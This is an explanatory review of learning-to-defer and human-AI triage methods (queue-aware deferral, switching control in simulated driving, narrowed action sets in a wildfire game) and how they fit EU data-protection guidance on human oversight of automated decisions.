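Some recent work, including *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), charges a fee for each consultation instead of capping the number of consultations. Under the threshold rule, a fee fixes t and lets the number of deferrals vary, while a cap limits that number and lets t adjust. A constant fee also does not depend on how many cases are already waiting.

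In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) let the threshold for deferring depend on the queue of cases waiting for experts. A language model answers each query and gives a confidence level, for example by generating several answers and counting how many agree. The system defers if the expected loss from accepting the model's answer exceeds the loss from adding one more case to the queue, including the extra waiting it causes later. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and the model is right 80% of the time at a given confidence level, so accepting its answer has an expected loss of 0.2. If deferring has a loss of 0.1 when the experts are free and 0.3 when they have a backlog, the system defers in the first situation and accepts the model's answer in the second.

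The system has to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level, using only cases that experts have finished. If a few unlucky early reviews made the model look better than it is, the system might stop deferring and never get the reviews needed to correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises toward the observed rate as reviews accumulate. They prove that the total extra loss from having to learn grows, at worst, roughly with the square root of the number of queries, so the extra loss per query approaches zero.

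In a simulation with 50,000 medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts could clear each deferred question before the next one arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs low when they were slower. Saketos and colleagues assume, however, that the experts are always right, so their rule accounts for how busy the experts are but not for how their accuracy varies between cases. They also leave the language model unchanged instead of training it for the cases it keeps.

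## Passing control back and forth, and human oversight, 2020–2026

In driving, each action affects the situation the driver faces next, whereas a doctor's grade on one eye photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. Suppose a machine would steer onto grass, for a penalty of 2, and then reach clear road, for no penalty. A person would stay on clear road at first but then find cars in every lane within reach, for a penalty of 10. The person does better on the first move, but the machine has the lower total penalty over both moves, 2 compared with 10.

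A triage policy for such tasks must therefore compare all the likely consequences of letting the human or the machine act. It must also account for the handover, because a driver who has just taken over may need a moment to assess the road.

### Learning when to switch

Gomez Rodriguez and his co-authors began with two drivers whose behaviour was fixed, so their method learned only when to switch between them. In *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020) add up three penalties at every step: one for what the car drives over, one for whoever has control, and one for any change of driver. Raising the penalty for human control reduces the person's workload, and raising the penalty for changes makes handovers rarer.

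The algorithm of Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues starts with no data on how either driver behaves. It keeps a range of plausible estimates for each driver and follows the switching policy that would perform best if the most favourable estimates were true. A driver with little data therefore gets a turn, which narrows the range for that driver. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that the average performance loss from learning approaches zero per step, as in the queueing system of Saketos and colleagues. On a real road, though, the algorithm would have to try out drivers while the car was moving.

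Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues tested the algorithm only in simulation. The machine had trained on empty roads, and the "human" was a program that judged obstacles with random error. The algorithm learned to use the machine when traffic was light and the human when it was heavy. The machine kept the behaviour it had learned for full automation, and the simulated human drove the same way however often control changed hands. The researchers acknowledge that real people often drive differently when control changes hands frequently.

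### Training a machine to share control

Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, train the machine and the triage policy together, and let the person's behaviour change. In each situation s, the policy compares the expected cost of giving control to each driver d:

Q(s, d) = c(d) + Σₐ p_d(a | s) · q(s, a)

Here c(d) is the cost of giving that driver control, p_d(a | s) is the probability that the driver takes action a, and q(s, a) is the expected cost of the action and everything after it. The machine acts if its total is no higher than the person's. During training, the policy sometimes picks a driver at random to gather data on the alternative.

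The control charges replace the cap on human decisions. Unlike the threshold rule, they can also favour the person. If the charge is 1 for giving control to the machine and 0 for giving it to the person, the machine takes over only where that saves at least 1. The person therefore keeps control even in situations they handle slightly worse than the machine.

Training starts from recordings of a person driving alone, so the machine can learn without endangering anyone. Because the recordings contain the person's actions rather than the machine's, the method reweights them. If the person turned left 20% of the time in some situation and the machine would do so 60% of the time, a recorded left turn counts three times as much. This works only if the person sometimes takes each action that the machine might take.

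Recordings of someone driving alone cannot show how that person drives just after a handover. In the next stage, the machine and the person therefore drive together, and the triage policy decides who acts at each step. The machine learns only from the steps it controls, so it specialises in those steps, as in differentiable triage. The proofs give the direction in which to adjust the machine, but Straitouri and colleagues leave open whether the whole procedure converges.

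### Three simulated drives

The test used a three-lane road made of square cells, on which the car moved forward for 20 steps. Clear road carried no penalty, grass a penalty of 2, stone 4, and a cell with another car 10. The "human" was again a program. It chose the next cell with the lowest penalty, without looking further ahead, and it treated one kind of obstacle as clear road.

In the first scenario, the simulated human driver ignored cars and the machine driver could not detect grass. Giving control to either driver added no cost. Together they had lower costs than either driver alone, and the machine drove about 45% of the time.

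The next scenario represented a person who wants to keep control, so each step the machine drove added a penalty of 1, while the human's steps added none. The human still ignored cars, but the machine could now detect every obstacle. The machine's share of the driving fell to about 25%, and it took over mostly to avoid danger. The penalty probably caused the fall, since the machine was more capable than before. The combination again did better than either driver alone, but a machine driving the whole way would have received a total control penalty of 20, so the combination could have beaten it without avoiding more obstacles.

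In the last scenario, the human always ignored grass and also overlooked cars at the moment of taking over, while the machine could not detect stone. Straitouri and colleagues compared their method with one that learned when to switch but did not train the machine further after it had learned to drive alone. The simpler method switched to the human to avoid a stone, and the human drove into a cell with a car. Their own method had learned to leave the machine in control at that point, and it had lower costs overall.

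In the other two scenarios, the methods did about equally well. Most of the benefit there came from choosing the driver, and retraining the machine added little, much as in the later comparisons of triage methods for neural networks.

The last scenario also exposes a gap in the method. Its triage policy takes only the road ahead as input, not who drove the previous step. It therefore cannot distinguish a person who has just taken over from one who has been driving for a minute, although only the first would overlook the car. The 2020 switching algorithm takes the previous driver into account but assumes that handovers do not affect people.

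The training would also be hard to repeat with real drivers, because it used 60,000 recorded drives and up to 200,000 shared ones, and the method had access to the exact probabilities behind the simulated human's actions. Straitouri and colleagues call for experiments in a real application.

### Narrowing the choice

Gomez Rodriguez's later work lets a person make every decision but limits the options. In classification, the system offers a set of likely labels, called a prediction set, and the person picks one. The person no longer has to judge when to trust the machine. Earlier researchers had considered that judgment essential for complementarity, in which the person and the machine together do better than either alone.

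Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) extended this to sequences of decisions in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. An AI scores every available action from 0 to 1. The system keeps the highest-scoring action and any other whose score, after a small random boost, comes within ε of it. If the scores are 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0, the person can choose between two actions when ε is 0.1 and among all four when ε is 1, but has almost no choice when ε is 0.

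The random boost makes the average result change gradually with ε, so a search algorithm can try a few values and discard whole ranges that do badly. Straitouri and colleagues prove a limit on how fast the result can change, but it is too loose to help. With the study's settings, it exceeds 1.5 million per unit of ε, in a game with scores from 0 to 100. They ran the search with a limit of 150 instead, and it found the best value of ε in their data.

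They tested the system on 1,600 people recruited online, who each played ten rounds of a game about fighting a wildfire. The map had 100 tiles of forest. At each step the player put out one burning tile, and the fire then spread at random to neighbouring healthy tiles. The system greyed out some burning tiles, which players could not select. The AI was a neural network trained on 150,000 games.

With the best setting of ε, around 0.1, players scored 29.65% better than people without help and 2.31% better than the AI alone, measured roughly by the number of tiles lost. If unaided people lost 100 tiles, the AI would lose about 72 and the two together about 70, so nearly all of the improvement came from the AI. The small margin over the AI is statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the researchers picked the best of more than 40 settings using the same games, which tends to overstate the best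 setting's advantage.

Still, this is better evidence about people than the driving simulations, because real players made the choices. It may understate what people can add, because the AI had the same map as the players. In other settings, people may know things the AI's data leave out, such as what a patient told a doctor, which is one reason to involve them. Straitouri and colleagues caution that results from a single toy game may not generalise, and that high-stakes uses would also need to account for safety and fairness.

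Gomez Rodriguez similarly says in CORDIS's *AI just needs a little of that human touch* that his group's models "essentially work as an additional head", and that the resulting decisions are better than a person or an algorithm could make alone. He also argues that judging models by how they support people, rather than by how they replace them, reduces the harm they could do to the public. His description fits the wildfire system better than triage, in which either a person or an algorithm decides each case.

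### What triage leaves unsupervised

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) is guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. It does not offer legal interpretation. The EDPS describes human oversight as at least one person actively monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. That person needs the means and authority to override the system, enough information to judge its decisions, and intentions that fit the role.

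The triage methods instead replace the model with a person on some cases. The consequences for oversight described here are inferred from the mathematics and are not findings of the papers. At a triage level of 0.2, people see at most one fifth of the cases, and the formula gives them no way to take over any of the others. The hardest cases do not necessarily reach a person either. If a model has a 40% chance of misreading a photograph and the doctor has a 45% chance, the photograph stays with the model. An overseer might well want a second opinion on it, but giving it to the doctor instead would raise the expected loss.

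A learned policy also determines which cases people see. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over unusual cases, because many systems cannot reliably assess their own limits. Triage provides an explicit way to hand cases over, which the guidance recommends. But the policy is trained on past cases, and in the experiments of Okati and colleagues it had the same network design as the model. A new kind of camera fault could cause both to make errors, and the photograph would then stay with the model instead of going to a person.

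A clinic could not find such errors from the doctors' answers on deferred cases, so it would also have to check some of the cases the model keeps. When a system makes too many decisions to review them all, EDPS suggests checking a representative sample, with more checks where risk is high or confidence is low. It also warns that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 photographs and its doctors can review 200. It defers 180 to them and has them check 20 more, chosen at random from the 820 that the model keeps. If the model is wrong on 1% of those 820, the checks will find about one error for every 5,000 photographs the clinic handles. Random checks would let the clinic estimate the error rate over time, but they would catch few individual mistakes.

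A clinic would also need to keep a fully automated model in reserve for when doctors are absent, because a specialised model does badly on the doctors' cases. The shared-driving machine has the same weakness if its driver falls asleep. Handovers from machine to human can also fail, and for much longer than the single step in the simulation. EDPS cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice disrupted its airspeed readings and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots, who lacked training for flying manually in such conditions, did not recognise that the plane had stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

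With action sets, a person takes part in every decision, so no case goes unseen. But action sets fail a different condition in the guidance, because the person cannot override the AI. In the wildfire game, a player who could tell that a greyed-out tile was the right one could not choose it.

### The case for triage

Triage directs scarce human attention to the cases where it reduces error most. In an invented example, a model misreads 30% of 200 difficult photographs and 1% of 800 easy ones, while doctors misread 5% of both kinds. The clinic again has enough doctors to read 200 photographs.

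| Who decides | Expected errors in 1,000 photographs |
|---|---:|
| The model decides all | 68 |
| Doctors take 200 at random | about 64 |
| Doctors decide all | 50 |
| Doctors take the 200 difficult ones | 18 |

The last row assumes a policy that can identify the difficult photographs without error, so a real clinic would gain less. But an imperfect policy could still do much better than spreading the doctors' time evenly.

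Triage also has people decide before any harm occurs, whereas sampling, according to EDPS, usually finds errors after the decision has taken effect. EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. Basic triage avoids this common problem because the doctor who takes over a case has no machine answer to copy. EDPS also warns that reviewers become less vigilant when errors are rare. Triage gives them fewer cases, a larger share of which need their judgement, although an unbalanced mix can itself lower people's accuracy.

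### When the model is better on every case

If the model's expected loss is lower than the human's on every case, the threshold rule defers no cases to people, regardless of how many they have time to handle. Any human involvement would then need a reason other than accuracy.

In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

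The system was better on average, but not necessarily on every case. It missed about one hard case in six, and the physicians may have solved some of those. A triage policy could benefit from this only if it predicted which ones. There may be few such cases, as in the study by Raghu and colleagues, where the gap between doctors and machine was far smaller.

The comparison also depends on which people take over. According to 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the news site TechCrunch objected that hospitals normally give such hard cases to specialists or teams. The triage formula should therefore use the human loss of those specialists or teams, which is probably lower than a generalist's. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also points out that the study was a simulation and did not establish what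 would happen to patients. Microsoft plans to follow it with research in a hospital.

Even if a model outperformed every specialist, there would be other reasons for oversight. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that complementarity measures only relative accuracy. A person and a model can achieve it while both are poor at the task, and average accuracy can improve while results get worse for some groups of people. Complementarity also does not measure who is accountable or how much effort the gain requires. The average loss that triage minimises leaves out these concerns too, unless someone adds them.

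A hospital that wants people to keep making decisions could add a control charge for each decision the machine makes, as in the second driving scenario. With Microsoft's figures for hard cases, the charge would have to exceed 0.47, nearly half the penalty for a wrong diagnosis, for the policy to give an average case to a generalist. Rather than set a charge that high, a hospital might prefer to have doctors check the machine's diagnoses and take responsibility for them. That requires a person and a machine to work on the same case, which the triage formula does not allow.
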